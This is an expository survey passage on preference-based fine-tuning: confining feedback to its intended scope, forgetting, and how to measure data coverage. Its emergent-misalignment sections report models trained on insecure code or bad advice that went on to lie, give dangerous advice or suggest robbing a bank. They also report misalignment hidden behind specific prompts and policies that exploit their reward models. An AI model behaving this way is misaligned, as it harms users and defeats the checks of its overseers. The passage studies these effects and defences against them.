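An AI judge then compared the two methods' responses to 100 unseen prompts. It judged the new method's responses more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. It judged them more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29, a difference close to what chance could produce.

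The meaning of the cost threshold is unclear. Like a reward, a cost fitted to pairwise comparisons has no fixed zero point, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF adds terms to its training loss that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so a cost of 0 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harm. Testing the difference between the new and old models' costs on the same prompts would avoid the problem, because an added constant would cancel. This test would also match the definition of a conservative update more closely.

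### How much change a small sample permits

Both methods permit little change when labels are few. For conformal policy control, suppose that none of n labelled responses is harmful. The ratios average 1 over the old model's responses, so their sum is about n, and capping can only reduce it. If the new model's samples include ratios at least as high as the limit, the highest permitted c is therefore roughly

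n · α/(1 − α).

With a 5% tolerance, the limit on the ratio is about 53 after 1,000 harmless responses and about 526 after 10,000. Ten times as many labels therefore raise the limit on a response's log-ratio by about 2.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues found the same relationship in their model of best-of-n sampling.

Long responses use up this allowance quickly, because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new model makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely. Allowing that full increase at a 5% tolerance would take roughly 330,000 examples labeled harmless. *VESPO* (2026) reports that the variance of these products grows exponentially with length. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) reports that the products can span several orders of magnitude in long records of an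 agent's work. A small calibration sample therefore keeps the policy close to the old model, even if the new one is better.

Chittepu and colleagues' final test avoids these ratios because it scores responses written by the new model. Its margin depends on how much the costs vary and shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of scored responses. Developers can score thousands of responses without new human labels. But the test uses human judgements only through the cost model, and training can exploit errors in that model as it can in a reward model. If the cost model underrates the harm of a new kind of response, scoring more of those responses makes the developer more confident in a wrong result.

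## How can feedback on one task be kept from changing others?

The main way to keep feedback on one task from changing others is to also train the model on prompts from the other tasks, teaching it to answer them as it did before. This preserves its answers to prompts that resemble the added ones, usually without making it much worse at learning the intended task. It preserves answers to other prompts less reliably, and someone has to decide which prompts the feedback should not affect.

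### Why a change spreads

Suppose a user wants shorter work emails, and a developer trains the model on pairs in which a short work email is preferred to a long one. Because the same weights also produce personal emails, the model may then shorten those too, although nobody complained about them.

A toy example shows how this happens. Suppose a language model's tendency to be brief is a score that adds a weight a if the text is an email and a weight b if it concerns work. Both weights start at zero. A work email's score is a + b, so training on work emails raises both weights equally. Raising that score by 2 sets a and b to 1 each, which also raises the score of personal emails by 1.

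Adding personal emails of the old length would prevent this, because the model can then fit all the examples only with a = 0 and b = 2. History questions with their old answers would not help, since they involve neither weight. The most useful prompts to add are therefore those that resemble the prompts the feedback is about but fall outside its subject.

Real networks show a similar overlap. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after training on narrow tasks. The changes in activity on the training prompts were moderately to highly similar to those on the test prompts.

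### From one sentence to a training set

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, designed a method for feedback that a user gives as a single sentence. The method, called C3PO, builds its own preference data in four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts where the feedback might apply.
2. For each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts, where the feedback applies, and near-scope prompts, which look similar but where it doesn't.
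3. The developer adds out-of-scope prompts from a general dataset.
4. The old model answers every prompt, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.

One sentence of feedback asked the model to answer specific Python coding questions with only code. "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in scope for this feedback, "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" is near-scope, and a question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope.

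Each revised answer counts as preferred to the original, so no person has to judge any pairs. Training then minimises

DPO loss on the in-scope pairs + λ₁ · E_out[−log π(y|x)] + λ₂ · E_near[−log π(y|x)],

where y in the last two terms is the old model's answer to an out-of-scope or near-scope prompt. Averaged over many such answers, each of these terms equals KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. They therefore hold the model to its old behaviour on prompts that the feedback doesn't concern.

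On in-scope prompts, if π_rev is the distribution of revised answers, the best policy for the DPO term is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · [π_rev(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^(1/β).

Suppose the old model writes short work emails 20% of the time, but 80% of the time when it revises them using the feedback. With β = 1, the new policy writes short emails 80% of the time without being given the feedback. With β = 0.5 it writes them 98% of the time, and with β = 2, 50% of the time.

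### How well the method confined the feedback

Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral-7B-Instruct with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half of these, and GPT-4 wrote the other half. The in-scope score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the average gain in following the feedback. The out-of-scope score is the average size of the change on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, so 0 is ideal. The overall score averages the in-scope score with one minus the out-of-scope score.

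| Method | In-scope gain | Out-of-scope change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus old answers to other prompts | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope pairs only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

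Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, C3PO achieved about five-sixths of the gain and caused less than a third of the unwanted change. DPO alone changed behaviour more outside the feedback's scope than within it. Adding the old answers improved both scores, perhaps because imitating good text counteracts DPO's tendency to move probability to responses outside the preference pairs.

The out-of-scope score measures only whether the model follows the feedback where it shouldn't. If a rule about emails made the model worse at arithmetic, the score would not show it. GPT-4 wrote both the training and test prompts for the near-scope set, in the same categories, so the test provides little evidence of how the model handles kinds of prompts that GPT-4 didn't generate.

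Stephan and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint, matching the old model's whole probability distribution at each token of its answers instead of imitating only the sampled tokens. The model then followed the feedback much less well in scope. In another test, they trained a separate set of added weights on each of two pieces of feedback, then summed the two sets. Across ten such pairs, the combined model followed both pieces of feedback about as well as separate models did, with no more change out of scope.

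Much of the later work on verbal feedback aims to learn more from each critique than a single score can convey. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on responses paired with critiques, then has it write as if the critique will be favourable. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) describes a model that answers again after seeing a judge's critique and learns to do as well without one. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, groups such methods by how much of the critique they keep. *More Than a Score* (2026) still lists limiting changes in unrelated contexts as one way to train on verbal feedback.

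### Emergent misalignment

The strongest evidence that training on one narrow task can change behavior on others is a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

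*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on good advice in the same subjects did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

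Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features people can often interpret. One feature, which they linked to a "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. So training can produce bad car advice by strengthening a feature that affects all answers, much as the toy model shortened work emails partly by changing the weight for emails in general. Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one subject.

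*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the explanation is still disputed. The effect can also depend on incidental details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in response length between the good and bad examples explained most of why a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once. Most of the experiments used synthetic data designed to be bad. When Wang and colleagues trained on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The experiments show that the effects of narrow training can spread very far, but not how often this happens with ordinary feedback.

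### What containment costs

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared training-time methods for keeping harmful behaviour from spreading to unrelated tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on harmful legal, medical or security advice, and asked it unrelated questions. They also measured whether the model still learned the narrow behaviour in the training data, and whether each method interfered with harmless tasks.

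Four of the safeguards were:

- a KL penalty on the training examples;
- a persona vector, which adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, so that the weights don't have to supply it;
- an inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that it is evil and is removed afterwards;
- interleaving, which mixes in 5% of harmless conversations.

The first two columns of figures in the table are averages over the four harmful datasets. The other columns show accuracy on arithmetic with redefined operators, on questions in Faroese, and on school mathematics, which a smaller model learned by reinforcement learning. All figures are percentages, and most come from single runs.

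| Safeguard | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Altered arithmetic | Faroese | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 38.4 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 38.2 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
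| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 36.3 | 38.5 | 40.3 | — |
| Interleaving, old model's answers | 1.9 | 36.6 | — | — | — |

The KL penalty reduced the spread but also nearly halved what the model learned in the trained subject, and it kept the model from learning the altered arithmetic at all. The penalty applies to the training examples, so it limits the change that training is meant to make. Soligo and colleagues also found that misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty. The persona vector was harmful mainly in reinforcement learning, where accuracy fell well below the untrained model's 66.3%.

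Like C3PO, interleaving constrains the model on other prompts, and it barely reduced learning of the intended task. The version that uses the old model's own answers comes closest to holding old behaviour fixed on unrelated prompts, and it removed about 90% of the misalignment. But with random interleaving, roughly 18% of answers were incoherent, about the same as in training without a safeguard. Using the old model's answers reduced that share to 14.5%, and using selected examples reduced it to 13.4%.

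Selecting the examples requires some knowledge of what might go wrong. Kaczér and colleagues deliberately misaligned several models on other subjects, then chose conversations that those models found much less likely than the normal model did. They also removed refusals because refusals had made the trained model less coherent. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in a model's reports about itself generally worked better than harmless conversations or an inoculation prompt.

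Stopping training early is another option. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it avoided emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. It failed for harmful medical advice, where the model learned the task and the misalignment together.

### Damage that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in harmless data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual test questions, but the rate was 22.3% with a system prompt telling it to write its answer as a Python string.

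The same thing happened when GPT-4o was trained on recipes. The fish recipes, which made up 20% of the set, contained poison, and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to one who was bored on a fishing trip. The normal recipes had taught it to behave well when a prompt didn't resemble the poisoned recipes.

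Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 conversations, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the Python prompt, which was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

Inoculation prompts left a similar weakness. After GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers under such a prompt, repeating the prompt led it to give misaligned answers to other questions. It did so 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them. In a test of two other models, training on a model's own answers reduced the problem substantially for one but not for the other.

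### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Training on a model's own answers may also limit losses of ability, such as the alignment tax. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates supplied answers, with reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's own successful ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. When the two methods reached the same performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their old ability, even without a KL penalty.

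The explanation from Shenfeld and colleagues is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the old policy. Suppose the old model solves a problem correctly in a short style 30% of the time and in a long style 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. The closest policy that is always correct keeps the same ratio of short to long answers, 75% to 25%, and its KL divergence from the old policy is 0.92 nats. If the supplied answers are all long, a model that imitates them perfectly has a divergence of 2.3 nats. The researchers prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct policy.

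They also claim that the KL divergence on the new task's prompts predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere. If so, a developer could estimate the damage without listing every ability to protect. They measured KL(π_ref ‖ π), the average log-ratio of old to new probability under the old model, whereas the usual penalty is KL(π ‖ π_ref). A curve based on this number explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models.

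In the image task, the researchers could also construct the correct labels that required the least change from the old model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting in this task depended on which solution the model learned rather than on the training algorithm.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a general-knowledge test, supervised training raised its score on that test by 11.1 points but lowered its score on other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the test score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Supervised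 training also caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

But they found only a moderate correlation, 0.52, between forgetting and the KL divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed. In one case, a model that imitated its own earlier answers diverged less than one that imitated a larger model (39 nats against 48) but lost more ability (35 points against 29). *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also suggests that output divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. It reports that models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

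How closely a model matches its teacher also affects how much it forgets. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model forgot more than a Qwen model when both were trained to imitate answers from a larger Qwen model.

A reply, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026), attributes much of the reported forgetting to poor training settings. In a rerun of one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, supervised training with different settings matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no loss elsewhere. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1 point but left scores on the old ones 9 points higher.

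Training on the model's own answers still had some advantage. On questions from the American bar exam, well-tuned supervised training gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on other tasks, while training on the model's own answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The two methods did about equally well on science questions and tool use. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the best results over many settings, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for their result than for Chen and colleagues'.

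The reinforcement-learning experiments based rewards on answers that a program could check, so their results are only indirect evidence about human preferences. The closest test of preference learning used SimPO, a method related to DPO that learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised training, which suggests that learning from comparisons doesn't protect old abilities if the answers don't come from the model being trained.

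### Choosing what to hold fixed

Developers still have to choose which other abilities to check. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the size of the weight changes and in the training loss, but neither distinguished runs with severe forgetting from the others. They did find that measuring only general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests led to the same choice of settings as measuring all nine kinds of ability in their tests. This smaller set of tests can detect only losses that occur alongside a decline in one of those three abilities, and the fishing-trip example shows how specific a loss can be.

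It can also be unclear which tasks the feedback covers. If a user asks for shorter work emails, a birthday message to a colleague could count as either work or personal. C3PO trains the model to follow GPT-4's classification, which the user may never see.

Feedback on one task should sometimes change others. Suppose a user objects to an invented source in an answer about history. If the developer treats legal questions as out of scope and the old model invents sources there too, C3PO's supervised terms will train the model to keep inventing them, which reinforces a fault that a conservative update would leave unchanged.

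Training on good examples can affect other tasks as widely as training on bad ones. Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, at least on the usual test questions, with about 200 harmless examples that did not have to be on the same subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread most strongly to tasks like the one in training, while training on good answers to almost any task reduced it to near zero. Keeping behaviour fixed on every prompt outside the training data would have prevented these improvements.

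Feedback in words has an advantage over preference comparisons because it can specify where it applies. "Never invent a source" applies to every subject, while a single comparison between two history answers doesn't show whether the lesson concerns history, sources or honesty in general. But a universal rule has no out-of-scope prompts, so the developer would have to change how the model handles sources while keeping the rest of each answer the same. C3PO's supervised terms can't do that, because they train the model to reproduce whole answers.

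## What would count as adequate coverage for open-ended text?

Preference data adequately cover a reply if people's judgements of other replies reliably predict how they would judge this one. None of the measures described so far fully captures this for open-ended text. Distance in a model's internal representation is one of the more promising substitutes, but it can miss a change as small as an added "not".

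### Five test cases

Suppose a user asks how to cook dried kidney beans, which are poisonous if undercooked. Labellers have approved the reply "You should boil the beans hard for ten minutes before eating them." The rest of the data is similar: short, accurate answers to cooking questions that differ in clarity and tone. Five other replies are useful for testing a definition of coverage:

- a paraphrase, "Give the beans a hard boil for ten minutes before you eat them";
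- the approved reply with "not" inserted after "should";
- a longer reply in the same friendly style, with added advice on soaking and storage;
- a reply in that style on a new topic, such as which expenses a freelancer can deduct from tax;
- a reply late in a conversation that has drifted over thirty turns from beans to dieting to how long someone can go without food.

The approval should carry over to the paraphrase but not to the reversed advice. In the other three cases, the evidence about clarity and tone probably still applies, but the data contain no evidence about the new facts.

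The table shows which of these replies are covered under each of six definitions. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes from a text, and two texts are close if their lists are similar.

| Definition | Paraphrase | "Not" inserted | Longer reply | New topic | Drifted conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | No | No | No | No | No |
| Token support | Usually | Usually | Less often | Often | Often |
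| Ratios over whole responses | Depends on the words | If the old model sometimes wrote it | Less often | If the model hasn't changed there | If the model hasn't changed there |
| Distance in a representation | Usually | Often | Usually | Varies | Varies |
| Features that matter to the reward | Yes | No | In part | In part | In part |
| Task categories | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, if someone classifies every turn |

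Defining coverage by the features that affect the reward is the only option that gives the right result in every column, but it requires the developer to already know what those features are.

### Counts and tokens

Labellers have judged none of the five replies, so exact counts can't distinguish them. The guarantee that Laroche and colleagues proved doesn't help either, because the count it requires grows with the number of situations, and every partial text is a separate situation. With GPT-2's vocabulary, replies to a single prompt have about 2.5 billion possible two-token openings. Reducing the uncertainty term in the bound to 0.1 would then take more than 5 trillion observations of each next token. The later proof by Wienhöft and colleagues requires far fewer observations, but nearly every count for open-ended text would still be zero or one.

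Token support is easier to satisfy, and Dai and colleagues found that reward models were less accurate on responses that lacked it. But it doesn't help with the beans example. "Not" is common after "You should", so the reversed advice passes easily, while a good paraphrase could fail because of one unusual verb. If one in every 1,000 acceptable tokens falls below the cutoff, the test also rejects about 5% of acceptable 50-token replies and 39% of acceptable 500-token replies.

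### How length distorts probability ratios

If a new model makes each token of a 500-token reply 1% more likely than the old model did, the whole reply becomes 1.01^500, or about 145, times as likely. Yet a reader might notice no difference in how the two models write.

The coverage coefficient has the same problem. Suppose a reply contains 500 places where the old model chose between two equally good words with equal probability, and the new model picks the first word 55% of the time. Each choice multiplies the coefficient by

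0.55²/0.5 + 0.45²/0.5 = 1.01,

so the coefficient for the whole reply is again about 145. Now suppose instead that the wording stays the same, but the new model gives the reversed advice about beans 10% of the time, up from 1%. The coefficient is then only

0.1²/0.01 + 0.9²/0.99 ≈ 1.8.

By this measure, a harmless change in word choice is a much larger departure from the data than a tenfold increase in dangerous advice. The low figure for the advice is reasonable if labellers have judged thousands of the old model's replies to this question, because some of those replies would have contained it. If they have judged only ten, probably none did.

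Ratios also give little information about a drifting conversation. The user's messages have the same probability whichever model is answering, so they cancel out. If the user steers the conversation to fasting and both models answer alike, the ratio stays at 1, even though nobody has judged any advice about fasting. The advice hasn't got worse, but the ratio doesn't show whether a reward model could evaluate a change in it.

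### The coverage principle

Counting how many responses have very large ratios is less sensitive to length than averaging the ratios. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use such a count to study how pretraining prepares a model for later training. Let π_good be a policy that does well on some task, and let π_ref be the pretrained model. For a chosen number N, they measure

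the share of π_good's responses for which π_good(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≥ N.

A small share means that few of the good responses are very rare under the pretrained model. Suppose π_good gives solution A 90% of the time and solution B 10% of the time, while π_ref gives them 30% and 0.01% of the time. The ratios are 3 and 1,000, so at N = 100 the share is 10%, all of it from B. If the reward is correct, a small share is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n sampling to do well with about N samples.

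The coverage principle is the finding that training a model to predict the next token improves this kind of coverage faster than it reduces the KL divergence. The two can differ because of a single missing response. If a response makes up 0.1% of the source text but is absent from the training sample, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence of the source from the model is then infinite, but the uncovered share is only 0.1%.

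Even a finite KL divergence can make coverage look much worse than it is. With a divergence of 10 nats, the general bound linking KL divergence to coverage guarantees an uncovered share below 10% only if N is above about 10^44. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to response length, while coverage didn't depend on length. Coverage sometimes got worse during training while the KL divergence kept improving, so the model version with the lowest divergence wasn't always the best one to sample from.

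Length can still matter in the worst case. For one family of models, the theory depends on how much real choice the text contains. Most tokens are nearly determined by the ones before them, so a long text may contain few real choices. The example with 500 free choices between synonyms is the opposite extreme.

For reasoning tasks, Chen, Huang and colleagues also define a version that compares only the probabilities of the final answer. This treats differently worded derivations of the same answer alike, as one would want for paraphrases. But most open-ended replies have no separate final answer to compare. The researchers leave "semantic" coverage, which would use a model's learned representations, to future work.

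All of this concerns whether a pretrained model can produce good responses. Preference data has adequate coverage if its judgements are enough to tell which responses are good. A model might answer a tax question correctly once in 50 attempts, but a reward model trained only on cooking comparisons might not identify the correct answer. Conversely, labellers may have compared excellent replies by human experts that the model would almost never write.

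Good coverage of the first kind can conflict with a conservative update. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures this coverage by the average number of samples needed to obtain one of the best responses. If that number is 6, best-of-600 sampling fails to draw one at most 1% of the time. But the paper constructs a case in which a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the best response extremely rare while the average reward keeps rising, even with exact rewards and a KL penalty towards the original model. Its remedy is to keep resetting the reference policy to the latest version of the model, which gives up the fixed old policy that a conservative update relies on.

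### Distance in a representation

A reward model with a separate scoring layer computes its score from the language model's internal representation, so it can recognise the same meaning in new words. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tested this by training reward models to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, then rewording all eight. Models with a scoring layer ranked every reworded pair correctly. Models that used the policy's token probabilities as the score, as DPO does, ranked only about 2% correctly. They did worse than chance because raising the probability of the approved words can lower the probability of other words in the same position, including synonyms.

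Realistic text is harder to cover. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that automatically paraphrasing prompts and replies lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the kind of task. Swapping the answer formats of the correct and incorrect solutions could lower accuracy on mathematics from above 95% to 73%.

Text encoders, which are networks trained to produce representations, fail more clearly on negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested widely used encoders by comparing sentences with their paraphrases and with their negations. One encoder gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.82 to a close paraphrase and 0.94 to its own negation. Across the encoders, when people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the first sentence was closer to the second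 than to its own negation in 77% of cases. When people had rated them as only roughly similar, the first sentence was closer to its negation in 52% of cases. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found a similar weakness in two models that match text with audio.

A reward model's representation could be better than these general-purpose encoders, but *When Distance Distracts* (2025) reports that people often clearly tell apart replies that are close together in it. Ordinary training also updates the model less on such pairs, because the size of each update grows with the distance between the two replies. The examples that could teach a reward model a small but important difference may therefore affect it least.

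If the representation is an average over tokens, a small difference is even easier to miss in a longer reply. Adding one "not" to a 500-token reply directly changes about a five-hundredth of the average, though it may also change how the network represents the words that follow.

In a conversation, small changes between turns can add up to a large drift that comparing each turn only with the previous one would miss. Suppose each turn's representation has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to that of the turn before, which is an angle of about 11.5 degrees. If every turn moves in the same direction, the similarity to the starting point falls to roughly zero after eight turns. Comparing each turn with the judged replies could reveal the drift, if the representation separates the topics well enough.

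### Does distance predict the reward model's errors?

The most favourable evidence comes from a representation trained on preference labels. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to compress each reply into a representation that keeps the information needed to predict people's preferences and discards as much of the rest as possible. They then measure how far a reply's representation s is from those of the reference policy's replies:

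distance = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

Here μ is the average representation of the reference policy's replies, and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. A difference of 5 from μ adds little to the distance in a direction where these replies have a standard deviation of 10, but a lot where it is 1.

They tested four language models on fifteen datasets. Replies that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model had much larger distances than the trained model's other replies. They report that a standard reward model's representation did not show this pattern.

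Penalising the distance during training also helped. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, a Llama2-7B policy trained this way won on 57% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 13% against one trained with a KL penalty and the same reward model. On harmlessness prompts, it won on 30% and lost on 24%. The rest were ties.

However, this method measures distance from the old model's replies, not from the replies labellers have judged. It could penalise a kind of reply that the old model seldom wrote, even if labellers had compared many examples of it. Also, GPT-4 looked for common patterns of exploitation, so the test provides less evidence about unfamiliar ones.

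Yu and colleagues' results provide further support, since their detector for choosing among finished answers worked better with a reward model's internal state than with a random network. But Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, found that closeness to the training data did not make replies safer. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three penalty weights, then trained each version further on school mathematics, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward.

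With a heavier penalty, the model's replies were closer to the average representation of the reward models' training data. But the reward models disagreed more about them, with an average standard deviation of 1.80 at the lightest penalty and 2.09 at the heaviest. The measure of reward hacking rose from 31 to 146.

This is weak evidence against distance in general. Three values fall in a particular order by chance one time in six. The hacking measure divides the reward models' score and the true accuracy by the sizes of their starting values, then adds up the periods when the score exceeded accuracy. For most of training, the score was below accuracy on that scale. Closeness to an average also differs from closeness to actual data. If half of the training replies concern cooking and half concern tax, their average may lie between the two groups, where there are no replies.

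### Categories drawn up by people

A developer could avoid relying on representations by listing kinds of task and checking that each has enough judgements. Anyone could inspect the list and see that the tax question belongs to a category with no data. Classifying every turn, not just the first message, would also show that the conversation about beans has become medical advice.

Broad categories can't separate good advice about beans from the opposite advice, but dividing the data more finely soon leaves too few judgements in each category. With 1,000 judgements spread evenly over 10 categories, a developer can estimate the reward model's accuracy in each to within about 10 percentage points. With 100 categories, the margin is about 31 points. Dividing the data by 20 topics, 5 lengths and 4 tones gives 400 categories with an average of 2.5 judgements each.

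A list of categories also doesn't show how much training on one category affects another. In Yuan's study of company filings, training badly damaged performance on one of the two tasks without preference data and barely affected the other, but both would have looked equally risky on such a list.

### The circularity argument

Knowing which features matter to the reward would solve this problem, but they are difficult to find. If a developer knew that people cared about accuracy, clarity and tone, they could use Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic estimate to see which of these the comparisons had covered.

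A developer can count an unjudged reply as covered only after deciding that it resembles some judged replies in the ways that matter. Changing "ten minutes" to "one minute" or to "10 minutes" replaces a single word, but only the first change could make someone ill. Which differences matter depends on what people care about, and the developer was meant to learn that from the preference data. If there are too few judgements to learn the reward, there may also be too few to learn which replies are alike, so a measure of coverage would be least reliable when the developer most needs it.

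The answer can also change with the prompt. Rewording the advice about beans makes no practical difference, but if a user asks for a more formal version of a letter, people will judge the result by its wording.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses how the choice of representation affects what a reward model can learn. The model has to give the same score to any two responses with the same representation. Suppose people prefer response C to response A two-thirds of the time, but the representation leaves out the only feature that distinguishes them. The reward model must then predict an even split, however many comparisons it is trained on.

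Including the missing feature removes that error, but if A also beats B and B beats C, it also reveals a cycle of preferences that no set of rewards can fit. Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable prediction error is the sum of two parts, one from merging responses that people tell apart and one from preferences that no score can fit. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second.

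In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest when the representation had an intermediate level of detail. Training the representation and the reward together does not guarantee finding that level. The analysis uses the true preference probabilities, so it leaves out another problem with scarce data. When a representation separates more kinds of response, there are fewer judgements for each kind.

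### What pretraining already supplies

The circularity is only partial, because a language model learns much about which texts are similar before preference training. The preference labels then have to show which of these distinctions matter, which should take fewer examples than learning the distinctions from scratch.

The paraphrase experiment supports this. The direction that best separated agreement from disagreement in the original replies also separated every reworded pair in models already trained to follow instructions, and about 97% of reworded pairs in models with only pretraining. A few examples were enough because the representations already grouped replies by meaning.

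Text representations often encode negation, but it has too little influence on the overall distance between them. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text encoders of models that match text with images. Adding "not" moved a text's representation by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts.

Cao used such information without retraining the encoder. Cao took sets of three sentences (an original, a paraphrase and a negation) and estimated how much each number in the representation helped to place the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation. Giving the helpful numbers more weight substantially improved performance on negation tests. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead fine-tuned an encoder on contrasting examples written by a language model, which improved its performance on negation and left its performance on general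 tests about the same.

Both methods worked because someone had decided negation mattered and supplied suitable examples. Cao applies the new weights only to tasks that depend on negation, since a search for everything on a topic should find both a claim and its denial. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) makes the general point that an encoder's measure of similarity depends on what it was trained to do. Pretraining supplies many such measures, and people still have to choose among them.

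Developers can sometimes make that choice without collecting new judgements. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a reply and an automatic paraphrase of it. This reduced the loss of accuracy from paraphrasing from 5.0 to 1.4 points on ordinary chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety questions, but the loss rose slightly on reasoning tasks, from 4.9 to 5.5. The new reward model was also more robust to kinds of alteration it had not been trained on. However, it was 2 to 6 points less accurate on the unaltered tests, perhaps because some differences in wording matter.

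The evidence for the reply is therefore strongest for paraphrases. Negation needs targeted examples. New topics remain a problem, since accuracy fell nearly to chance when a reward model trained on mathematics judged other subjects. These experiments also score one response at a time, so they don't show whether a representation would detect gradual drift in a conversation.

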